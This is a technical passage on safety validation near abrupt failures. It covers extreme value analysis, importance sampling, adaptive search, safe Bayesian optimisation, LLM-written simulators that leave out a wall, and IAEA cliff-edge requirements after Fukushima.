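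Sensor noise spreads the map's mistake over a wider range of readings. With the dock robot's measurement error of 2 cm, the predicted and true risks both change gradually instead of jumping, and their curves are a centimetre apart. The largest difference between them falls from 100 to 20 percentage points, but the difference stays above 10 points for nearly 5 cm. The average error is still 0.1%. Random tests are now more likely to land where the map is badly wrong, but engineers can learn little from a single result there. At the worst point, the map predicts a 40% chance of a fall and the true chance is 60%, so engineers would need many runs at the same reading to notice the mistake.

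## Can near misses warn of a sudden failure?

Near misses can warn of a failure if the system gets measurably closer to failing before it fails. For example, if a robot wanders towards the edge of a loading dock, engineers can use its record of shrinking clearances to estimate how often it will go over. But if the robot drives off because its edge sensor went dead, it may have had no near misses beforehand.

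Near misses are far more common than accidents, so methods that use them need much less driving than methods that count failures. Some simulation methods also use near misses to search for dangerous conditions.

### From near misses to a failure rate

Extreme value analysis is a branch of statistics for estimating how often events more extreme than any on record will occur. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives the example of a sea wall that has to last 100 years, when engineers have only ten years of sea-level measurements. They fit a curve to the highest levels on record and extend it to estimate the highest level in a century.

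To apply this to a machine, engineers first choose a proximity measure, which is a margin with a known value at the point of failure. For a robot that drives along the dock, this could be its smallest distance to the edge on each pass, where zero means a fall. They then keep only the worst values, either the smallest distance of each day or every distance below a threshold, such as 20 cm. Keeping one value per day wastes data if a day has several close passes.

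The next step is to fit a curve to the amounts by which these passes go beyond the threshold. For a high enough threshold, theory suggests a family of curves called the generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that a close pass goes beyond the threshold by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the model gives zero probability to any excess y above σ/|ξ|.

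Suppose the robot makes 10,000 passes without a fall, 1,000 of them closer than 20 cm, and σ is 2 cm. A fall means going 20 cm beyond the threshold, so the last step is to put y = 20 into the formula and multiply by 0.1, the share of passes that are close.

| Shape ξ | Close passes that go more than 2 cm beyond the threshold | Estimated rate of falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 1 in 10,000 passes |
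| 0 | 37% | 1 in 220,000 passes |
| −0.1 | 35% | Never |

The three curves are nearly the same where there is plenty of data, but differ widely at the edge. The 3/N limit from counting is one fall in 3,300 passes, whatever the shape of the tail.

If the threshold is too low, the fit mostly describes ordinary driving, and if it is too high, there are too few values to fit. Engineers usually look for a range of thresholds over which the estimate of ξ stays steady.

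### What 250,000 km of driving showed

*TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), a project with Volvo Cars, tested the method on about 250,000 km of driving, mainly in Germany and Sweden. Trained test drivers drove the cars, so the researchers could compare the estimated rate of rear-end collisions with crash statistics for human drivers.

The two proximity measures tested were time to collision, which reaches zero on impact, and the brake threat number, which is the braking a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the maximum braking it is capable of. When the brake threat number is 1, the car must brake as hard as it can to avoid the collision.

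The brake threat number, with one choice of threshold, gave an estimate of 3 million km between collisions, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.22 to 8.38 million km. This estimate was close to the figure from crash statistics. Counting collisions would have required about 15 million km of driving with five collisions, or 59 times as much data, to reach similar precision.

With time to collision as the measure, the same driving data implied that the cars would never have a rear-end collision. The estimates of ξ were between −0.17 and −0.19, so the fitted tail ended before the cars touched. Even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval did not reach the point of impact.

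Nilsson and colleagues attribute this to the fact that very different situations can have the same time to collision. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 2 m/s from 2 metres away has one second left, and so does a car that approaches at 20 m/s from 20 metres. The slow car needs to brake at only 1 m/s², but the fast one needs 10 m/s², which is more than its tyres can deliver. Most of the lowest times to collision in the data came from cars travelling below 10 m/s, often in situations that were not very dangerous. The measure suits head-on collisions during overtaking better, because the time left determines whether the driver can finish the manoeuvre.

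The results also depended on the choice of threshold. Three automatic methods for choosing it kept 176, 3,477 and 5,429 of about 130,000 peaks in the brake threat number, and gave ξ values of −0.085, 0.130 and 0.102 respectively. The fit to the 176 most extreme peaks implied that collisions are much rarer than crash statistics show, although its wide confidence interval included the rate in those statistics.

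Nilsson and colleagues suggest that the tail may contain two patterns because drivers behave differently when a situation becomes serious. If so, this change made the drivers safer than their moderate near misses implied. A machine could instead become less safe than its moderate near misses imply. Autoware did not brake at all in a narrow group of turning cases at Mcity, and a curve fitted to the runs in which it braked would have made it look safer than it was.

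The Swedish results cover only rear-end collisions and human drivers, and the researchers did not study how sensor errors affect the estimates. More recent work uses a wider range of data. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies the brake threat number to Volvo field data and weighs several criteria to choose the threshold. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of near-miss measures, describes how Anis and colleagues used automated vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. But more data cannot correct a measure that ranks situations wrongly. Betschinske and colleagues note that the data may not meet the theory's mathematical conditions, which is a significant threat to the method's validity and depends partly on the measure.

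### A drift and a dropout

Suppose the first of two dock robots steers imprecisely and falls when an unusually large error takes it over the edge. Its falls and close passes then have the same cause. If ξ is zero, the estimate of one fall in 220,000 passes is about right.

The second robot steers like the first and has the same clearances, but on one pass in 20,000 its edge sensor drops out and it drives straight off the dock. A test of 10,000 passes has a 61% chance of including no dropout, in which case the two robots' records look alike. The analysis then gives one fall in 220,000 passes for both. The second robot falls about once in 18,000 passes, 12 times as often as the analysis predicts.

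More passes without a dropout would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate, because the tail was fitted to steering errors, which provide no information about the sensor. The limit from counting is much looser, but it is correct for both robots.

The closest of 1,000 close passes would typically have a clearance of about 6 cm. If the second robot does fall during the test, and no pass has a clearance between 6 cm and zero, that gap suggests the fall had a separate cause. The fall is then the only evidence of the robot's main hazard, although an engineer might remove it as an outlier because the sensor had malfunctioned.

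A better remedy is to measure whatever leads to the failure. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) recommends a measure that registers closeness to failure from all causes. For the edge sensor, engineers could record how long each dropout lasts. If the robot can stop in time as long as no dropout exceeds half a second, then a dropout of 0.3 seconds is a near miss, even in the middle of the warehouse. Engineers can fit a tail distribution to these durations if long dropouts are longer versions of short ones, which might be true when dust builds up on the lens. This would not predict a snapped cable, because there may be no short dropouts before the cable snaps.

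The same approach can work for a threshold inside software. Betschinske and colleagues describe a proposal by Schrimpf and colleagues to measure how close an emergency braking system comes to intervening, and to use the cases in which it behaved incorrectly to estimate how often it will brake for no reason. The car either brakes or does not, but the quantity that triggers the braking can approach its threshold gradually, so engineers can find near misses that nobody watching the car would see. They need access to the system's internal data, which an outside tester may not have. A neural network's score may also mean little in unfamiliar conditions.

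Åsljung also proposes using extreme value analysis to monitor vehicles already in service. In a simulated trial, this monitor stopped unsafe software much sooner than one that waited for crashes. A monitor based on clearance would give no early warning for the robot whose sensor drops out, so operators should also count actual failures.

### Making rare conditions common

In a simulator, engineers don't have to wait for dangerous conditions. With importance sampling, they simulate these conditions more often than they occur in real use, then give each result a weight to correct for this. The estimated failure probability is

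(1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), with W(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here n is the number of simulations, and F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The probability of condition x is p(x) in real use and q(x) in the simulations. A condition that the simulator makes 100 times as common gets a weight of 1/100.

The earlier warehouse robot passes the dock edge on one trip in 10,000 and falls on half of those trips, so its true rate is 0.00005 falls per trip. Engineers simulate 1,000 trips and send half of them past the edge, so each trip past the edge has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 trips end in a fall, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005. The typical error is about 5% of the true value. Ordinary random sampling would need nearly 7 million trips to be as accurate.

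The hazard function can jump at the edge without causing a problem here because the engineers knew where to look. But the robot could have a second fault: on one ordinary trip in 10,000, sunlight blinds its sensor and it drives down a stairwell. The true rate of falls would then be 0.00015, three times as high.

The 500 simulated trips on ordinary routes have a 95% chance of missing this fault. If they miss it, the engineers get the same estimate as before, 0.00005, with the same apparent error of 5%. If one trip hits the fault, that trip has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.002, 14 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test is correct. But the estimate from a single test is almost certain to be badly wrong, and its calculated error usually doesn't show this.

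If the engineers had sent every simulated trip past the edge, the estimate would also be biased, because they would never observe a fall in the stairwell, no matter how many trips they ran. Importance sampling is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every condition that occurs in real use and can cause a failure.

### Mcity's crash rate for Autoware

Mcity's Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate, while Mcity's competency test gives a pass or fail. Liu and colleagues ran Autoware through about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity's test track, with traffic lights, roundabouts and other cars. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

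At each step, for every manoeuvre a nearby car could make, the test program multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. The program adds up these products for each car and makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the car with the highest total. The other cars drive normally. The weight for a whole lap is the product of the weights at each step.

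The probability of a crash depends on how the tested car will react, which is not known in advance. Liu and colleagues therefore use a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the tested car. They chose a model of a human driver, calibrated on real driving. It guides the test well if the same situations are dangerous for a human and for Autoware.

This is plausible when another car cuts in sharply, but less so for faults peculiar to software. In one simulated lap, Autoware had a green light to turn left but stopped in the intersection and blocked traffic. It had predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. A human driver would probably not have seen that car as a threat, so the surrogate would have done little to make the situation more common in the test. The test found this fault anyway, as well as the one that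 left Autoware stuck in a roundabout. But it might easily miss a fault that appears once in a million laps and that a human driver would not have.

Liu and colleagues describe the altered traffic as a weighted average of natural driving and dangerous manoeuvres. The natural part is needed so that manoeuvres the surrogate rates as harmless can still happen. But the formula they print contains only the dangerous part, multiplied by a constant of 3,000, so its probabilities add up to 3,000 instead of 1. If the program also left out the natural part, the estimate would miss crashes caused by manoeuvres that the surrogate wrongly rated as harmless.

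As in the competency test, the simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the figure of 3.01 leaves out any crashes that a sensor dropout would cause.

Liu and colleagues checked that the simulated traffic was realistic by comparing the crash rate among its human drivers with the real rate. The rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulation and 3.00 in Michigan's records. This supports the model of how people drive around each other, but does not test how they would react to a car that stops at a green light.

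Autoware's high crash rate also made it an easy case. Ordinary random sampling needs about 96 crashes to measure a crash rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. Observing that many takes about 32,000 miles of simulated driving at Autoware's rate, but 32 million at the human rate. As a system gets safer, the test depends more on its surrogate, and the remaining failures are more likely to be ones the surrogate does not predict.

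### Searching for small margins

Adaptive search methods use the margins in their own simulations to find dangerous conditions, so they do not need a surrogate. Åsljung uses one called subset simulation. Engineers first simulate perhaps 1,000 random conditions and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. They make small random changes to these to generate 1,000 new conditions, with margins no larger than the largest one kept, and again keep the worst 10%. They repeat this until a large share of the simulations fail.

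Each round reaches conditions ten times as rare as the last. If a tenth of the simulations fail after five rounds of selection, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.1, or one in a million. Ordinary random sampling needs about 11 million simulations to estimate such a probability with a typical error of 30%. If every simulation were independent, six stages of 600 simulations, or 3,600 in total, would be enough. In practice the search needs more, because each new condition resembles the one it came from.

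Subset simulation uses only the order of the margins, so it depends less on the choice of measure than extreme value analysis does. Åsljung tested several measures on a cruise control system with emergency braking, in simulations where another car cut in. All gave estimates fairly close to the true failure rate, and measures based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable did slightly better.

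Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2020, moves towards failure more smoothly. It multiplies the probability of each condition by e^(−βm), where m is the margin, instead of discarding the safest 90% at each stage. As β grows from stage to stage, the simulations concentrate on conditions with small margins. A neural network learns to reshape the conditions from one stage so that they overlap with the next, which makes it easier to calculate how much rarer each stage is. The method also uses the slope of the margin to choose which conditions to simulate next, so a margin that only ranks conditions correctly is not enough.

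Both methods can handle a sudden drop if the margin shrinks before it. A search that follows shrinking clearances will reach the edge of the dock, even though the outcome changes suddenly there. If the simulator records only "fell" or "did not fall", every safe condition gets the same result, and nothing guides the search toward the edge.

Failures are hardest to find when similar conditions leave a wide safety margin. Suppose sunlight at a particular angle blinds the robot on one trip in 20,000, and it falls, but at slightly different angles it stays well clear of the edge. The first 1,000 random simulations have a 95% chance of missing this failure. All later simulations start from the smallest margins found so far, so they cluster around some other hazard and are unlikely to include that angle of sunlight. If one of the first 1,000 does include it, the search concentrates on that case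 and estimates about one fall in 1,000 trips, which is 20 times too high.

Engineers can repeat the search from new random starting points. To have a 95% chance that at least one search starts with a case of blinding sunlight, they need about 60 searches. Together, these searches begin with 60,000 random simulations, as many as engineers would need to find the fault by ordinary random sampling.

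## What happens when a robot learns or plans near an edge it has not seen?

A robot that learns or plans near an edge it has not seen can cross it, even when every earlier trial went well. Its data come from the safe side, and a model fitted to them usually predicts similar results beyond the edge. A robot that tunes its own controller or plans its own route also chooses the conditions it meets, and it favours the ones with the best predicted results. If its model leaves out an edge, the robot may reach that edge far more often than a random test would.

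### Exploring inside a confidence band

The dock robot could find its own best speed for approaching the edge by trial and error, but it would fall in some of the trials. Safe exploration methods restrict the robot to trials that its data so far suggest are safe. Researchers have used the best-known one, SafeOpt, to tune quadrotors and deep brain stimulation.

SafeOpt models a safety function f(x), such as the clearance left when the robot stops after an approach with setting x. A trial is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold h. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results. For every setting, tried or not, it provides a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near past trials and larger further away. Together they form a confidence band,

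μ(x) ± β · σ(x),

where β sets the width. The lower edge of the band, ℓ(x), is the pessimistic estimate.

The learner starts from at least one setting that engineers know to be safe. It adds a new setting x to the safe set if some setting x′ already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x′) − L · ‖x − x′‖ ≥ h.

This is the covering argument with a pessimistic estimate instead of a measured margin. The learner then looks at the safe settings that might be best or might help enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the widest band. It updates the model and repeats.

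Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out what the guarantee requires. With a probability that engineers choose in advance, such as 95%, no trial falls below h. This holds only if L really is a Lipschitz constant of f, and if the band contains f at every setting throughout the search. One valid width is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

The second term allows for noise. R is the noise level, K is a matrix of similarities between past trials, λ is the noise variance in the model, and δ is the accepted chance that the band is wrong. B is an upper limit on the norm of f, which grows as f gets rougher. For the usual Gaussian processes, a function with a jump has no finite norm, so no β is large enough. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety limits at once, and its guarantee also depends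 on continuity.

### A jump in one dimension

The robot that starts braking 60 cm before the edge normally slows at 1 m/s². Above 0.90 m/s, its software now switches to gentler braking, at 0.6 m/s², so that tall loads don't topple. The engineers don't know about the switch. They set h to zero and L to 1 cm of clearance per cm/s, which would be correct up to 1 m/s if the braking stayed the same. A trial at 0.80 m/s leaves 28 cm of clearance, with a band of 2 cm on either side.

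| Speed | Pessimistic estimate from the trial at 0.80 m/s | True clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m/s | 26 cm | 28 cm |
| 0.85 m/s | 21 cm | 24 cm |
| 0.90 m/s | 16 cm | 19.5 cm |
| 0.91 m/s | 15 cm | −9 cm |
| 0.95 m/s | 11 cm | −15 cm |

The pessimistic estimate stays positive up to 1 m/s, so the learner may try 0.95 m/s next. If it does, the robot needs 75 cm to stop and goes over the edge. Smaller steps would not give a warning, because trials at 0.82, 0.85 and 0.89 m/s all fit the smooth curve, and each one narrows the band around a prediction that is wrong above 0.90 m/s.

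If the clearance instead fell by the same 27 cm on a steep ramp between 0.90 and 0.91 m/s, an L of 28 would be valid. The learner would stay safe, but it would need about 13 trials to get from 0.80 to 0.90 m/s. The engineers would also have to know how steep the ramp was before the trials began.

In practice, the guarantee is often missing even for smooth functions. Fiedler and colleagues write that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used rules of thumb for the band, which void the guarantee. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, found that most practical applications still fix β at a value such as 2 or 3. They say this may still produce usefully cautious behaviour, but cite a group that reported safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings.

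Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant, LoSBO, whose safety requires only bounded noise and a valid L, with no limit on the norm. Stenger and colleagues note that finding L is not trivial, and suggest using a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. For the dock robot, the simulation would not help if it left out the switch in braking, nor would the analysis if it stopped at 0.90 m/s.

### Learning from crashes

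Engineers can let some robots fail. If a small robot falls over in a laboratory, they can pick it up and use the failure as data. However, a failed trial often gives no measurement, only the label "failed". Researchers call this problem learning with crash constraints.

Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, developed a Gaussian process that can use both kinds of result. A successful trial provides a measured value of some quantity that leads to failure, such as motor current. A failed trial shows only that this quantity was above an unknown threshold c. The model estimates c along with everything else, and the probability that setting x succeeds is

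Φ((c − μ(x))/σ(x)).

This has the same form as the risk curve at the dock. The outcome flips at the threshold, but the method works because the underlying current changes smoothly with the settings.

Marco and colleagues tested the method on Solo, a four-legged robot that was learning to jump. Higher jumps need more current, and too much current makes the voltage drop, which shuts down all the motors in mid-jump. The learner adjusted four controller settings over 50 trials. Ten trials failed, all in the corner of the range where the controller reacted most strongly. The best jump raised the robot's body to 0.784 m, compared with 0.65 m after manual tuning. The robot stands 0.25 m high at rest, so it rose about a third further than it did with manual tuning.

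The learner estimated the threshold at 112.34 amperes, summed over the peak currents of eight motors. Ten repeats of the best jump averaged 104.48 amperes with a standard deviation of 1.32, which puts the average about six standard deviations below the estimated threshold. The estimate is useful, but it is not a safety limit, because nobody had measured the current in a failed jump and the method assumes beforehand that the threshold is probably just above the highest current in a successful trial.

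In a simulated comparison with two settings, 79% of this method's trials were safe. SafeOpt's trials were all safe, but it never left its starting region and so missed better settings elsewhere.

### Smoothing over the crash boundary

Many engineers use a simpler approach and give every crash a fixed bad score. Stenger and Abel (2022) explain in *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* that this can worsen a Gaussian process's predictions, even far from the border between success and failure. The score jumps at that border, and the Gaussian process can fit the jump only by assuming that results change quickly everywhere.

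One remedy is to invent a score for each crashed trial by fitting the model to the successful trials, taking its prediction at the crashed setting and making it worse by a few standard deviations. This steers the search away from the crash without creating a large jump in the scores. In *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints*, von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to connected water tanks, where an experiment "crashed" if the water rose too high. None of the 33 trials crashed with a limit of 7.5 litres and three did with a limit of 6.1 litres, but the controller improved by about a third in both cases.

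The 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 studies on real hardware and still treats smoothness at the crash border as important for these models. This is reasonable for finding a good controller, but the invented scores depend on the model's predictions and don't measure how bad a crash is or how abruptly the risk rises. An engineer who later used the fitted surface to map the hazard would see the risk rise gradually where, in the real system, it might jump.

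### A simulator without a wall

A planner searches a model of the world for the actions with the best predicted result, so it can also fail at an edge that the model leaves out. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026) studied this problem in code world models, which are simulator programs that a large language model writes from a description and some recorded runs. An automatic test accepts a program if the program reproduces those runs.

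The simplest experiment has a cart on a straight track. At each step, a push a between −1 and 1 changes the cart's speed v and position x:

v′ = v + 0.1 · (3a − 0.3v)

x′ = x + 0.1 · v′.

There is a wall on the right, for example at position 8. If x′ reaches it, the cart stops there, however fast it was going. The cart starts near 0 and moves for 80 steps. It earns a small reward for each step it spends on the far left and about three times as much for each step on the far right, but the wall blocks the way to the larger reward.

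The acceptance test uses 40 runs with random pushes, for a total of 3,200 steps. In the experiments with language models, a program passes only if it predicts every step to within a billionth. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so the cart stays near its start and seldom reaches the wall.

The planner, by contrast, simulates 200 sequences of pushes in the program at each step and carries out the first push of the best one. Many of the sequences hold the same push for several steps, and such sustained pushes can take the cart to a wall at position 10 in 30 steps.

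Aguilar Martín first tested the planner with a hand-written program that was exact except that it left out the wall. With a correct program, the planner averaged 17.77 wherever the wall was.

| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Chance that 40 random runs all miss it | Planner's average reward with no wall in its program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.00002% | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.3% | 0.00002 |
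| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

The third column follows the (1 − r)^N law for counting failures. At every wall position, the planner hit the wall in all 20 runs and then kept pushing against it, because the program kept predicting that the next push would carry the cart through. A wall that is harder to reach at random is therefore much harder for the test to find, but it hinders the planner almost as much.

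The planner still did no worse than random behaviour in a typical run. With the wall at 8, random pushes had a higher average only because of a few lucky runs. The planner did slightly better in 86 of 100 paired runs.

### What the language models wrote

Aguilar Martín then asked GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, to write the program. All 40 programs were exact when the description included the wall. Otherwise, the result depended on whether the recorded runs touched the wall.

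For the cart with its wall at 8, 20 of 40 separate samples contained no contact with the wall. Each of those 20 led to a program that passed the test but had no wall, and the planner got stuck against the real one. The same happened with all 15 such samples for a pendulum with a hard stop. A better language model could only have guessed that the wall was there, because a correct program and one without a wall match these samples equally well.

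When the samples did include the wall or the stop, the models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts, often from only a few contacts. Two of the other six programs had rules that were too narrow, and the test rejected both. One of these stopped the cart only if it was within 0.15 of the wall and moving slowly enough. The remaining four programs had the correct stop for the pendulum but also an invented one on the opposite side, where their samples had no data. All four passed the test, and three also passed a fresh set of 40 runs.

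The models did much worse in two dimensions, where a point moves across a plane and freezes if it is about to enter a circular or square region. In 156 attempts with samples that showed the point freezing, no program recovered the region. In the main experiment, half of the programs replaced the circle with a straight boundary.

GPT-5.4 sometimes failed even when the data were sufficient. A simple least-squares fit found the circle from 12 of 20 samples, while GPT-5.4 found it from none, even when the prompt stated that the region was a circle. When the prompt also gave the circle's centre, GPT-5.4 calculated the radius exactly in all 20 cases. A stronger model might match the least-squares fit.

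These failures matter less for safety than the missing wall. In the main experiment, the test rejected all 76 programs whose samples included contact with a region. The four programs that passed came from samples with no contact, and the planner got stuck using them.

### Why a planner seeks out the missing wall

Suppose a robot can choose from 200 routes, and its model is right about 199 of them. On the last one, the model shows floor where there is a dock edge, which makes the route look like the shortest. A robot that picked routes at random would take it about once in 200 trips, but a planner that picks the shortest route takes it every time. An error in the other direction, such as a wall that doesn't exist, would only make the planner avoid a good route. Optimisation therefore makes optimistic errors much more common in use than in a random test.

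In the cart experiment with the wall at 8, random pushes reached the wall in 1.1% of runs and the planner reached it in 100%, about 88 times as often. Forty runs of random pushes without reaching the wall would suggest that such pushes reach it at most about 7% of the time, but this limit does not apply to the planner's runs.

The incentive to go for the large reward also grows as the cart moves right. In the program without a wall, pushing right as hard as possible beats every plan that stops short of the large reward, by at least 0.33 when the cart starts from rest and by at least 26 when it is already at position 6 and moving right at speed 5.

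How much harm an error can do depends on how often the planner consults the model where it is wrong. If rewards run from 0 to 1, Aguilar Martín shows that

|J(f) − J(f̂)| ≤ q,

where J(f) is the average reward with the correct model, J(f̂) is the average with the faulty one, and q is the probability that the planner consults the faulty part during a run. A different planner, which searched in another way, seldom considered plans that crossed the wall, and it lost almost nothing. It was not safer because it knew more, and the same limited search could make it miss real rewards.

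The suddenness of the edge also mattered. Aguilar Martín replaced a wall at position 4 with a smooth patch of extra drag and left the patch out of the planner's model. Random runs revealed the missing patch slightly more often than the missing wall. Leaving out a weak patch did not hurt the planner's performance. Leaving out a stronger one improved it, because the correct model made the planner too cautious.

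Smooth errors are also easier to rule out, because a large one must cover a minimum volume of conditions. Aguilar Martín calculated that, for any system and program with a Lipschitz constant up to 5.77, passing the test ruled out an error as large as the one from the missing wall wherever the test runs gave enough coverage. But only 1.9% of the planner's queries to the model fell where coverage was sufficient. The certificate would not have covered the wall anyway, because the wall has no Lipschitz constant.

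### From a simulated cart to a real dock

All of this comes from a single study, for which Aguilar Martín designed three small simulated systems to show the effect. Their physics is deterministic, and a stuck cart loses reward but breaks nothing. Sensor noise of up to 0.1 in each reading did not change how often the test missed a wall at position 4, but with noise of up to 1, the test accepted the program that left out the wall on 32 of 200 samples. The study did not test random disturbances to the motion or a simulator that someone else had built. It shows that an accurate model can pass a random test and then fail whenever a planner uses it, but not how often this happens with real robots.

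A real acceptance test would probably not rely on random pushes alone. In the cart experiment, running the planner once in the real system would have revealed the wall. A second random sample helps less. With the wall at 8, the chance that a program without the wall passes the test falls from 63% to 40%. Tightening the required accuracy does not help, because the program is already exact everywhere except at the wall.

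Aguilar Martín also tried a planner that marks the places where a prediction has failed and discards any plan that crosses them. For the cart and the pendulum, the planner needed only one contact to mark off the wall or the stop. The method was less reliable in two dimensions, and in the hardest setting the planner stayed stuck in 7 of 20 runs. The machine also has to hit an obstacle once before the planner can avoid it. A cart would only get a bump, but the dock robot would fall, so engineers would need to run that first trial at a mock edge a few centimetres high.

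## How does nuclear regulation treat abrupt failures?

Nuclear regulators require engineers to look for abrupt failures in a plant's design and keep the plant well away from them. Engineers can't let a plant melt down to find out where the danger begins, so they can't use a method that has to fail once before it learns, such as a planner that learns from collisions. The regulators' approach doesn't depend on risk varying smoothly, but engineers need to know roughly where the plant would fail. That is much easier to work out for a plant facing a flood than for a neural network.

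### The cliff edge effect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes nuclear safety standards. Its main standard for plant design is *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). Several countries base their licensing rules on it, according to *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2024 training course by IAEA safety officer Luis Hernandez.

The IAEA's glossary defines a cliff edge effect as one in which a small deviation in a plant parameter makes the plant switch abruptly to a different state and behave in a severely abnormal way. The IAEA's 2016 commentary on the design requirements interprets "plant parameter" broadly, as any physical variable, design feature, equipment condition or hazard size that can affect the plant.

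The definition concerns how the plant responds, not how likely it is to fail. A plant may respond abruptly when water reaches a certain height, but its chance of an accident rises gradually with the forecast height because forecasts are uncertain.

SSR-2/1 requires a design conservative enough that a small deviation does not lead to a cliff edge effect. The safety analysis must also show that the margins against such effects are adequate. Equipment that is the last defence against a large or early release of radioactive material needs a margin even against natural hazards worse than those the plant is designed for. None of these provisions sets a number for the margin or limits how steeply risk may rise.

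GSR Part 4 (Rev. 1), the IAEA's standard for safety assessment, covers all nuclear facilities and activities. In a draft of the revision, the IAEA (2014) listed a margin to avoid cliff edge effects among the approved changes.

Both standards date from 2016, but the IAEA has started to replace SSR-2/1. Its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) scheduled drafting to start in the third quarter of 2026 and publication for the second quarter of 2031. The new version will cover more types of reactor, and its stated aims still include margins against cliff edge effects.

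### Ten centimetres over the wall

Suppose a plant's sea wall is 200 metres long and its top is 6 metres above normal sea level. Behind it is a flat yard of 20,000 square metres with no drainage. If the sea rises H metres above the wall, a standard engineering formula puts the flow into the yard at about

1.7 · 200 · H^(3/2) cubic metres per second.

| Sea level above the top of the wall | Depth in the yard after half an hour |
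|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 cm | 9 cm |
| 5 cm | 34 cm |
| 10 cm | 97 cm |

The diesel generators, electrical switchgear and cooling pumps are in buildings with door sills 30 cm above the yard. If the sea rises 2 cm above the wall, shallow water covers the yard but stays below the door sills, while another 3 cm is enough for water to enter all the buildings.

Backups offer little protection against an event that disables all of them at once. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply once in ten years, and each of its three backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If these failures are independent, all three generators fail together one time in a million, so the plant loses all power once in 10 million years. But if a storm cuts the outside supply and floods the building that houses all three generators once in 10,000 years, it causes blackouts 1,000 times as often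 as independent failures do. A fourth generator in the same building would barely reduce the risk, because the flood would disable it too.

The IAEA warns that cliff edge effects are more likely when one parameter can affect many systems at once, as when flooding exceeds the design level. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres hit Fukushima Daiichi in Japan and reached reactors that stood about 10 metres above sea level. It flooded generators and switchgear, and three reactor cores melted. One air-cooled generator at another reactor kept working, which let the operators keep two reactors safe.

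### What changed after Fukushima

The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) reports that a review begun after the Fukushima Daiichi accident found no significant weaknesses in the agency's requirements and led to only a small set of amendments. Some of these amendments matter a great deal for abrupt failures. Regulators had mostly asked whether a hazard slightly worse than the design level would cause a disaster. The IAEA now interprets the requirement for equipment that serves as the last line of defence as also covering hazards significantly worse than the design level.

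Other amendments strengthened the separation between successive layers of protection. Designers must also allow for connecting mobile pumps and power supplies, and may have to provide a second way to remove the reactor's heat. Luis Hernandez illustrates the new emphasis on margins with the 18-metre embankment at Japan's Hamaoka plant.

European regulators responded with "stress tests", which were mostly calculations, inspections and reviews by experts from other countries. Operators determined how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the level the plant was designed for before the plant lost essential safety functions or its fuel was damaged. For floods, they also had to identify which buildings and equipment the water would reach first.

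The operators then assumed that power supplies and cooling failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and calculated how long they would have before the fuel was damaged. A cliff edge can also depend on time. A plant running on batteries may have working instruments and valves for eight hours, then lose them within minutes.

This method searches for the point where the plant's response changes, whereas an ordinary acceptance test checks only whether the plant survives a chosen load. The result depends on how accurate the model of the plant is. If a drawing leaves out a cable duct between two basements, the calculation may show only one basement flooding when a real flood would fill both.

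### Finding the weakest point

The IAEA proposes defining a safety margin as the difference or ratio between a parameter's actual value and the value at which a component fails. This margin measures the distance to failure in terms of the load, such as metres of water, whereas the robot's clearance after a stop measures how well a particular run went. A load margin doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, because it remains valid even if everything fails at once at the limit. Engineers don't always have to find the exact limit if they can show that it is far enough away.

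Engineers can find the margin of a whole plant by combining the limits of its parts. If the plant needs both of two parts, it fails at the lower of their limits, and if either part is enough, it fails at the higher one.

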